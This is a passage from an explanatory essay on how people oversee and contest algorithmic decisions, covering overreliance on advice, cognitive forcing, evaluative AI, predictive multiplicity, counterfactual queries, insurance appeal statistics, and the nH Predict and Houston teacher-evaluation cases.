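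Their account raises a question about what counts as a mistake. Suppose the system recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who approves both has relied on the system appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, even though he couldn't have known from the files which borrower would default. Fok and Weld prefer to judge his reliance by whether he should have expected the system to do better than he would.

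A loan officer can check whether an applicant's file is correct, but not whether she will repay. Judging him on errors in the file is therefore fairer than judging him on defaults, because it separates bad luck from mistakes he could have caught. Suppose one file in 100 contains somebody else's missed payment, and phoning the company that supplied the record takes ten minutes. He would spend nearly 17 hours on calls for each error he found. If the screen showed the date of birth on the payment record next to the applicant's own, each check might take ten seconds, or about 17 minutes per error. The dates don't explain how the lender's formula works, but they could help him catch a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name.

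### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can change what people do before they accept a recommendation, instead of improving the explanation. Interventions that push people to think harder about a decision are called cognitive forcing. The most obvious one is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's. Another is to make them wait for the advice.

Miller describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested three forcing methods. The methods reduced overreliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't significantly improve overall performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, explain that participants also followed less of the correct advice. Participants liked the forcing methods least, even though these methods worked best against wrong advice. A lender that chose software based on its loan officers'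 preferences would probably not choose this design.

Fok and Weld say that cognitive forcing also slows people down, takes more effort and leaves them less satisfied, though they give no figures. If an officer with 120 files a day spent two extra minutes on each to reach his own view first, he would need four more hours a day. He could do this only for the files where a mistake would do the most harm.

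A person's first answer is most useful if they reach it independently, and someone who knows the system well may not be able to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues discovered this by accident in a pilot for their third experiment. They asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but after seeing how the model handled earlier apartments. People with the simple, visible model gave first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned its weights. The researchers therefore changed the design to collect every estimate before introducing the model.

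An officer who has used the lender's formula for years might do the same, and decide to refuse the applicant with the namesake before seeing her score. The system's result would then match his decision, and he might feel more certain than if he had not been asked to decide first.

The order in which people get help may also matter over months of use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that, over time, people came to rely more on tools that give direct answers than on tools that support deliberation. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but it raises a fair concern about the other experiments, many of which show people a few dozen cases at most.

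### Flagging unusual cases

The red message about bedrooms and bathrooms is the most promising result for flags, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see it and it improved their corrections. Flags also save effort, because an overseer has to slow down only for the flagged cases and nobody has to explain the whole model to them.

But the researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them up. A system in real use would need a way to detect unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, but that model would make mistakes too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 loan files contain a serious problem, and the detector flags half of those along with 5% of the sound files. It would flag 10 files correctly and 49 wrongly. A loan officer who found nothing wrong in about five of every six flagged files might start ignoring the flags.

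A flag can also catch only errors that look unusual. A home with three bathrooms and one bedroom looks odd, but two missed payments look ordinary, so a detector that compared the applicant with other borrowers would probably miss the error in her file. It might catch the error if it instead compared the name and date of birth on each record. The lender therefore has to decide what kinds of mistake to look for before it can design a useful flag.

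### Evidence for and against each option

Miller thinks decision support should often leave out the recommendation. He compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller thinks decision support should be more like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI.

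For a patient with chest pain, an ordinary system might recommend a diagnosis of pneumonia and highlight part of the X-ray. An evaluative system would let the doctor choose which diagnoses to examine, or help her narrow down a list. If she suspected heart failure, it would show her the findings for and against that diagnosis. She could then ask the same about pneumonia and compare the two diagnoses before deciding.

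The argument rests on research into how experts make decisions. They tend to use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one option, and a typical explanation reinforces this by giving only the case for that option. An explanation also gives the expert a second problem. A doctor, for example, has to work out why the system's diagnosis was pneumonia as well as what is wrong with the patient.

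Evaluative AI should reduce one kind of overreliance, because it gives people no recommendation to follow. They could still rely too much on the evidence it presents. For example, a biased system that treated weak bones as a sign of pneumonia might list them as evidence for it. A doctor would probably find that mistake easier to reject when it is written in a sentence than when it is shown in a highlighted picture.

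Miller's case for the design is theoretical, supported by studies of other systems. He also mentions asking an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and all but three chose Prudence. That is weak evidence about what people would want at work, because the name "Bluster" puts people off, and participants in the cognitive forcing experiment disliked thinking harder when they actually had to do it.

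Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit is closest. They expect that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could see at once which was shortest. This prediction supports Miller's proposal to give evidence about every option, at least where the evidence settles the question. In medicine it often won't, and the doctor will have to weigh, for example, a suggestive X-ray against an inconclusive blood test.

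The main drawback is that the approach takes time. Miller recommends it for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, which excludes an officer with four minutes for each file. It also deprives people of good recommendations. Suppose that evidence without a recommendation raised doctors' accuracy on the difficult cases in Microsoft's study from 36% to 60%. Following MAI-DxO, which was 83% accurate, would still mean 23 fewer wrong diagnoses in every 100. The proposal is therefore most attractive where people and the system are about equally good, or where the person has relevant knowledge that the system lacks.

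A bank could use evaluative AI for difficult applications. For the applicant with the namesake, the software would list her income and her five years in the job as evidence that she would repay, and two missed payments as evidence that she wouldn't. The officer would see the disputed payment as a separate item, which is better than a score of 20, but he would still need some reason to doubt that it was hers.

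## Do explanations give grounds for overturning a decision?

An explanation can rarely prove that a lender should have approved someone it refused. Usually it can show at most that the model is wrong about either that applicant or someone similar. Freiesleben and colleagues establish this limit for counterfactuals, LIME and anchors. They also identify three kinds of evidence that can give stronger grounds for challenging a decision: an incorrect record, disagreement among equally well-supported models, and relevant facts that the model leaves out. Discrimination is the main exception to the limit, because a counterfactual can show directly that a person's race changed the result.

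### Two standards for a correct decision

The lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay, which nobody can observe in advance. The variable *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is normatively correct if it approves an applicant with *y* = 1 or refuses one with *y* = 0.

Since the lender can't see *y*, it has to choose how much risk to accept. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and let τ be the threshold that this probability has to exceed. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. The lender doesn't know *p(x)* either, so it relies on a model's estimate, *p̂*, and on the features in the file, *x̃*:

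- Normatively correct decision: approve if *y* = 1.
- Epistemically correct decision: approve if *p(x)* > τ.
- Actual decision: approve if *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 80% and 100 applicants each have a 70% chance of repaying. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but about 70 would have repaid, so those refusals are normatively wrong.

Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so a borrower can't use them to argue that the lender should take more risks or ignore missed payments. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit because they expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, where a lender will find it hard to reject standards it has already adopted.

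### Errors somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas hoped that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what should count. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a large decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Few people would expect a larger loan to be safer, and two applications this similar should presumably get the same decision.

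If the two loan applications should get the same decision, the tree is wrong about exactly one of them, since it approved one and refused the other. The mistake could be refusing the applicant's loan or approving the larger one.

An invented example from the same paper shows how the refusal can be right. Each applicant has a rating *x* between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability that they will repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. Its model estimates this probability as 2*x* for ratings below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for the rest. Ratings less than 0.1 apart count as similar. The first two rows of the table follow the paper's counterexample, except that the paper uses a rating of 0.25 where the table has 0.26. At 0.25 the model's estimate would be exactly 50%, which isn't enough for approval. The other two rows apply the same model to a different pair:

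| Rating | True probability | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | Refuse | 40% | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | Refuse | 52% | Approve |
| 0.74 | 74% | Approve | 52% | Approve |
| 0.76 | 76% | Approve | 48% | Refuse |

An explanation can show applicants that a slightly different rating would have reversed the decision, but not which of the two decisions is wrong. An applicant refused at a rating of 0.20 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. She is right that both ratings deserve the same decision, but that decision is refusal, so the model's mistake is approving at 0.26. Another applicant, refused at 0.76, learns that he would have got the loan at 0.74. He is also right that both ratings deserve the same decision, but in his case it is approval, so the model was wrong to refuse him.

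The intuition can also be mistaken. Any lender that approves some people and refuses others has to draw a line, and some very similar people will fall on opposite sides of it. For example, a lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise similar 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the applicant who wanted 1,344, it gave the amount requested a positive weight, although a larger loan should make repayment less likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a LIME weight has the wrong sign and LIME fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probability estimates nearby are wrong. The fit is close enough when LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's contribution to LIME's formula. To see why, suppose the true probability rises with a feature but LIME's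 line falls. An accurate model would also have to rise, and a rising curve can't match a falling line any better than a flat line does. The flat line's average squared error equals that variance, so if LIME's error is smaller, the model can't be accurate everywhere nearby.

But a wrong estimate can lead to a correct decision. In the invented example, the model gives someone rated 0.6 an 80% chance of repaying when the true chance is 60%, and its estimates fall as ratings rise. It still correctly approves everyone rated between 0.5 and 0.7.

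For anchors, the relevant intuition is that certain facts are sufficient reason to approve someone. A smaller tree refused all 83 people in its training data who had certain current-account records and wanted loans for more than 31 months. If people with good enough savings should get loans that long, the tree was wrong about the ten of the 83 who had such savings. The other 73 can't use this mistake to overturn their own refusals, and the ten didn't need to see the anchor to object that their savings were sufficient.

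Most models make some errors, so finding one nearby is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. Errors were especially easy to find in the large tree, which was right about 68% of applicants. The lender would have been right slightly more often by approving everyone, since 70% of applicants in the data were good risks.

An explanation that isn't enough to overturn a refusal may still justify reviewing it. If the model is wrong about exactly one of two similar applications, and nothing suggests which, the applicant has a roughly even chance of being the one it misjudged. That is far above the 5% chance of error at which a review was worthwhile in the earlier example.

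### Wrong records

Correcting the file of the applicant with the namesake raises her score from 20 to 35 and turns the refusal into an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a refusal is epistemically wrong if three conditions hold: the model's decisions are epistemically correct, she can prove her true features, and the model would decide differently given those features.

So she needs her bank statement and also a run of the model on the corrected file, to show that the error mattered.

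A lender could object to the first condition, since no model is right about everyone and the 35 might be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the lender would then be questioning the model it relies on. Their reply is persuasive, because a lender that doubts the 35 has even less reason to trust the 20, which it computed with the same formula from worse data.

### When equally good models disagree

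Suppose that both missed payments really are the applicant's. The lender's developers might have chosen a formula that was just as accurate overall but deducted 10 points for each missed payment instead of 15. Under that formula she scores 40 − 20 + 10 = 30, and the lender approves the loan. Her refusal then depends on which formula the developers chose, and the evidence doesn't favor either one.

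Freiesleben and colleagues don't count every model of similar accuracy as a rival. The rivals have to come from the same development process and the same data, and differ only in choices the developers could reasonably have made, such as a model's settings or the random numbers used to start its training. For any applicant, they then prove that

chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

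Suppose there are 100 such models, of which 35 approve the applicant and 65 refuse her. If refusal is correct, 35 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 65 are, so a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her.

This doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the 35 mistaken models are the ones that approve her, and every model that refuses her is right. To see how far apart the two figures can be, take 1,000 applicants who each divide the models 35 to 65, and suppose that 100 of them should get loans. The lender draws a model at random for each applicant. On average, the results are:

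| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Should get a loan | 35 | 65 |
| Shouldn't get a loan | 315 | 585 |

The lender makes 380 mistakes, or 38%, which is above the 35% minimum. But only 65 of its 650 refusals, or 10%, are wrong. Working out that 10% requires knowing how many of these people deserved loans, and nobody can tell that from the split among the models.

The outcome of one loan wouldn't settle which model was best. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that one can't validate prediction methods by comparing individual predictions, because the usual scoring rules are meant for forecasters who make many predictions.

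Disagreement among models is therefore a weaker reason to reverse a refusal than an incorrect record. If models disagree, the refusal was partly arbitrary and the applicant can fairly complain, but approving the loan might still be the wrong decision.

The bound for multiplicity assumes that the file is correct, and the result about wrong records assumes that the model is correct. A lender should therefore correct the file before comparing models. For the applicant with the namesake, the two formulas give different decisions on the uncorrected file, with scores of 20 and 30, but the same decision on the corrected one, with scores of 35 and 40. Matching decisions aren't evidence that the file is correct. If it wrongly listed four missed payments, the scores would be −10 and 10, and both formulas would refuse the loan.

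*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers of high-risk systems measure this disagreement for each person. Its "conflict ratio" is the smaller of the two shares, so it would be 0.35 here. Developers can estimate it by training a few hundred models with different settings on resampled data, but varying only the settings misses much of the conflict. In one test on data about reoffending, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, while more than two million models disagreed about 52%.

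A ratio of zero proves little, because the models may be too alike. The ratio also depends on the type of model and on which models count as good rivals. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. A lender could reasonably reply that a model so much less accurate than its own should not count as a rival. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that people review cases with high conflict instead of leaving them to the system. A loan officer would then know where his own judgement is most needed.

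In at least one real setting, the choice between similarly accurate models doesn't change the prediction for most people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a decision support system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and fairness and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. Most of the differences were for people whose estimated risk was close to the threshold.

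Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". This policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who didn't reoffend, down from 43% under their basic scoring model, but missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

That principle applies less clearly to loans. A lender with the same policy would approve anyone whom at least one model approved. Adding models to the set could only increase the number of approvals, so whoever decided how many models to train would also decide how lenient the lender was.

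A lender could instead try to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes earlier work that finds groups of cases where two models disagree strongly and moves the models' predictions closer together. Some corrections reduce disagreement but also reduce accuracy. In that case, the applicant would lose her evidence of arbitrariness without getting a better decision.

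### Facts outside the model

The third kind of evidence is a fact the model doesn't use. Suppose people with the applicant's features repay 70% of the time and the lender requires 80%. Refusing her is epistemically correct given those features. But she has a guarantor, someone who has promised to repay the loan if she doesn't, and this raises the probability of repayment to 90%. Given everything relevant, the lender should approve the loan.

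Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. For instance, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating should look at the student's earlier drafts even if the detection software can't. They also prove that a lender who makes ideal use of an extra fact will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions than one who ignores it.

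If all mistakes count equally, the proof requires a threshold of 50%. For example, a lender with an 80% threshold approves all of 100 applicants who each have an 85% chance of repaying, and on average 15 default. If an extra fact reveals that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%, the lender approves the first half, of whom 2.5 default on average, and refuses the second half, of whom 37.5 would have repaid. Mistakes rise from 15 to 40. But if a bad approval costs €8,000 and a wrong refusal €2,000, the total cost falls from €120,000 to €95,000. The argument for using extra evidence therefore holds if mistakes count in proportion to their cost.

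The lender probably has no model of how guarantors affect repayment, so the applicant has to persuade somebody that hers makes enough difference to change the decision. She also chooses what to submit, and will mention her guarantor but perhaps not that her employer is about to close. The lender can reduce this problem by asking every applicant the same extra questions. Freiesleben and colleagues think extra evidence should matter most when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the case.

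Some refusals are normatively wrong even though no evidence could have shown it at the time. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant who looks like a bad risk in every respect but who would have won the lottery and repaid the loan.

### What counterfactuals can and can't reveal

Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside, so their results don't cover discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual can be good evidence of discrimination. If Kenji, the rejected job applicant, would have been hired had he been white, he doesn't need to show which outcome was accurate. He was wronged because his race made a difference, and this would be true even if race helped the employer predict performance.

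Huang and Grote claim only that Kenji's counterfactual is enough to start a review. It doesn't prove that he should get the job, since a fair reviewer might reject him for another reason. It also doesn't prove that the model disadvantages his racial group as a whole. His complaint is about his own case, and a model might treat racial groups similarly on average and still reject him because of his race.

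Counterfactuals can also miss discrimination. If race isn't among the model's inputs, changing it can't alter the output, but postcode may act as a proxy for race in a segregated city. A lender could truthfully tell a borrower that her race was never an input, even though her postcode lowered her score.

Huang and Grote are less optimistic about two other kinds of error. In one, the model relies on a pattern that is generally sound but doesn't hold for a particular person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so this reason doesn't apply to him.

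The counterfactual helped Yaojun see which pattern to question, but his reason to doubt the prediction came from his thalassaemia diagnosis. He also had to know about iron, vegan diets and his disorder to see the connection. Even then, his argument undermines the model's basis for the prediction without showing that the prediction is false, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

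The other kind is a mistake in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can compare that figure with her own ratio and discover the mistake. But a counterfactual about her savings wouldn't help her find it, and the bank can't know which counterfactual she needs. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should instead ask her whether its records are correct and run the application again if they aren't.

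### A limited number of questions

Because no single counterfactual suits everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own. Behm could ask whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview, or whether being of a different race would have. He would choose the questions, so the employer couldn't show him only the counterfactuals that favored it. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people see what the decision would be for a limited set of inputs they choose.

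*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right called "counterfactual interrogation". People could use it before going to court, and in high-risk fields a licensed representative might ask the questions for them. Stewart argues that someone who learns only that her risk score was 0.73 can't check the score or test alternatives, however well she understands it.

Stewart's survey of legal cases gives this argument some support. Challengers who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the difference, since challengers with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The classification probably also exaggerates the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having had no access if their claims about the system stayed general, and vague claims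 tend to fail regardless of access.

People who are allowed only a few queries have to choose them well. They could begin with the most likely explanation, or spread their queries over different kinds of features. Huang and Grote also propose providing case workers, because people may not realise which facts about themselves are relevant. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have connected it with a personality test. A case worker who had seen similar rejections could suggest a query about the disorder.

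Letting applicants test changes to their data can expose a lender's trade secrets. The applicant knows that her score is 20. She tests three changes separately and gets 30 with €10,000 more income, 35 with one fewer missed payment and 22 with one more year in her job. From these three queries she can work out the lender's whole formula, if she guesses that it is a simple sum. The lender would reveal much less by returning only "approve" or "refuse", and a complex model would take many more queries to copy. But applicants can pool their answers, so limiting the number of queries per person may not protect the model for long.

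Queries can also expose private information about other people, such as those in the training data. Methods for preventing such exposure work only if the number of queries is small, but each extra query improves a person's chance of finding something useful. Huang and Grote suggest limiting the number of queries according to what is at stake.

Finally, people can use what they learn to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Huang and Grote worry that this would mostly help people who are already well off, and so increase inequality. A lender could make gaming harder by allowing an applicant to query only the facts she disputes, but then she couldn't test whether her race mattered.

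Huang and Grote don't say how much of this downside is acceptable. When a record is wrong, a lender can avoid most of it by showing applicants their files and rerunning the model for them after a correction. Queries are most useful for testing suspected discrimination, where the applicant has good reason not to rely on an explanation the lender selected.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already provide access to all these kinds of evidence. The GDPR's right to express a view could cover facts such as the guarantor, and a broad right to explanation could cover what-if access and disagreement among models. The first reading seems natural, but the second is harder to support, because telling someone how different data would have changed the result gives her less than letting her choose the data. For disagreement among models, they rely partly on a recital about minimising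 errors, and recitals aren't binding.

### When a person decides on advice

Both papers mainly analyse decisions that a model makes by itself, and some of their arguments don't apply when a loan officer makes the decision with a model's advice.

The argument about wrong records carries over best. If the officer read the same file, the namesake's payment misled him and also distorted the score. The corrected score of 35 doesn't prove he would have approved the loan, but it removes a reason he probably relied on, so he should at least decide again. Facts outside the model may be easier to raise with a person, because an officer with the authority to depart from the score can consider a guarantor without waiting for a new model.

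Disagreement among models is a weaker ground for overturning a decision when a person makes it, because a different score might not have changed that person's decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored every applicant from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73% of them. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random.

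Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an average increase of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the higher score could still have improved their chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or considered them but discounted small differences. The university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and set no threshold. A loan officer who sees "refuse" next to a score of 20 may well be more influenced than these admissions officers were.

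Similarly, a counterfactual about race can show that race changed the score but not that it changed the officer's decision. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people can reduce or increase a system's bias. Staff who screened calls to a US child welfare agency narrowed the gap between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommended default and impose harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. What-if access to the software would not have revealed the judges' part in this, because it can't test how a judge would have decided if only the defendant's race had been different.

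## Do challenges change decisions in practice?

Challenges often change decisions, but few people make them. The best figures come from US health insurance, where insurers must report how many of their refusals people appeal and how many they then reverse. These figures don't show how often insurers are wrong, and they contain little information about the part algorithms play.

### Appeals against health insurers

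Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer has to approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

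Appeals succeeded even more often for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined 19 insurers' decisions on admission in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. UnitedHealth, one of the two largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

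People who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal much less often and usually lose. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care patients had already received. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from in-network providers and upheld 66% of the refusals that people appealed.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
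|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

Part of the difference may come from why insurers refuse claims. On HealthCare.gov, only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim. A patient can often fix a missing code by resubmitting the claim, which doesn't count as an appeal.

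### Why a success rate isn't an error rate

A 95% success rate might suggest that insurers wrongly refuse nearly everyone. But take 1,000 requests for admission to a nursing facility. At the June 2024 rates, insurers refuse 120 of them. Patients appeal about 22 of the refusals and win about 21, which leaves 98 refusals that nobody challenged. Suppose for simplicity that a refusal is wrong whenever the insurer would reverse it on appeal. If all 98 unchallenged refusals were right, insurers were wrong in 17% of their refusals. If all 98 were wrong, the figure is 99%. In general,

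error rate = *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

where *s* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *w* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong. Appeals data supply *s* and *w* but not *u*, and when *s* is small the result depends almost entirely on *u*.

*u* may not equal *w*, because the people who appeal aren't a random selection. They probably have stronger cases than average, or doctors with more time to help them. Some people with strong cases may be too ill to appeal. A reversal doesn't always correct a mistake either. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied, in which case the insurer could have been right both times.

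Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew 250 prior authorization refusals from one week in June 2019 and had coding experts and, where necessary, physicians review the eligible files. It estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Between 2014 and 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed. The years differ, and the 75% includes disputes over payment, but the reversal rate was probably much higher than the error rate among all refusals.

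The same source gives a rough idea of what share of wrongful refusals appeals correct. In 2018 insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of them, about 6%, on appeal. If 13% of that year's refusals were also wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones, even if every reversal corrected a mistake.

Some of the wrong refusals followed a rule exactly. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the insurer allowed only one such device in that time. Medicare has no such limit, and the reviewing physicians concluded that the patient couldn't walk safely with a cane alone. Anyone who knew the insurer's rule could have predicted this refusal, but the patient also needed to know Medicare's rule to contest it.

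The review also found errors that individual appeals might never have exposed. One insurer's claims system was programmed incorrectly, so it treated an in-network physical therapist as out of network and rejected a claim for $108, a sum so small that few people would bother to appeal. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

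A low success rate for appeals is as ambiguous as a high one. According to the American Hospital Association, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The insurers may have made better decisions about these services than about nursing facilities, or been more reluctant to admit mistakes about expensive care.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

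None of these figures separates refusals that involved an algorithm from other refusals. The best-known dispute over such an algorithm concerns nH Predict, a program that forecasts the care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that the companies used it in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

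The surviving claims rest on the insurer's contract documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made the decisions, and it could rule for the patients even if the program's forecasts were accurate.

UnitedHealth Group denies that the program made the decisions. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, are allowed to approve care but not to refuse it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, it says, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman, reporters for the medical news site STAT, that the company uses the tool to inform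 families and caregivers about the help a patient may need, not to decide coverage.

The forecast could influence the result even if a doctor signs every refusal. For instance, if coordinators tend to refer patients who have stayed longer than the program predicted, the forecast helps determine who is at risk of refusal. Evidence on whether this happens would include how often doctors approve care beyond the predicted date, how long they spend on each file, and what happens to employees who often depart from the forecast.

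The patients are now entitled to some of that evidence. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. They must also produce records of how their internal AI board reviewed the program, and of how the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care are paid, evaluated and disciplined. They don't have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines, because the court wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to a claim about the contract. For this challenge, records of how people used the output matter more than a full account of the model.

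The available statistics can't show whether nH Predict led to more refusals. The court cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict program in 2019. Because both were introduced together, either could have caused the increase. Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, but it doesn't use nH Predict in those settings, according to a company declaration that the court accepted. A high refusal rate therefore isn't reliable evidence that the program was involved.

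The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke their contracts. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing about whether the companies could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). A ruling may eventually bring compensation, but it will come years too late to give anyone the weeks of nursing care they wanted.

### The Houston teachers

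Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success, although they never proved that any score was wrong. Their school district used a statistical model to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and treated a low score as grounds for ending their employment. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

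The district had told teachers what the score was supposed to measure, but they couldn't check it because they lacked the data and formulas needed to repeat the calculation. The district didn't verify the scores either. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert had more access to the system than any teacher would normally get, but even the expert couldn't reproduce the scores.

The district also resisted correcting errors, because a correction for one teacher meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone and could change other teachers' scores. Suppose, for example, that the pupils of three teachers improve by 10, 12 and 14 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 12. The scores are −2, 0 and +2. If the first figure should have been 16, the average rises to 14 and the scores become +2, −2 and 0. The second teacher now has the lowest score, although that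 teacher's data haven't changed. With the loan formula, correcting one applicant's file doesn't change anyone else's score.

The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let their fair-procedure claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check the accuracy of scores that could get them dismissed. The ruling did not require SAS to publish its software. The judge reasoned that if a public body can't give people fair procedure while keeping an algorithm secret, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm for such decisions. Later that year the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

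The teachers challenged a policy collectively, and they succeeded because they could show that nobody was able to check the scores. A single teacher whose score looked wrong would have had no evidence to show a reviewer. The teachers also had a union, a lawsuit and legally protected jobs, while most rejected job applicants have none of these.

### A residency applicant's own test

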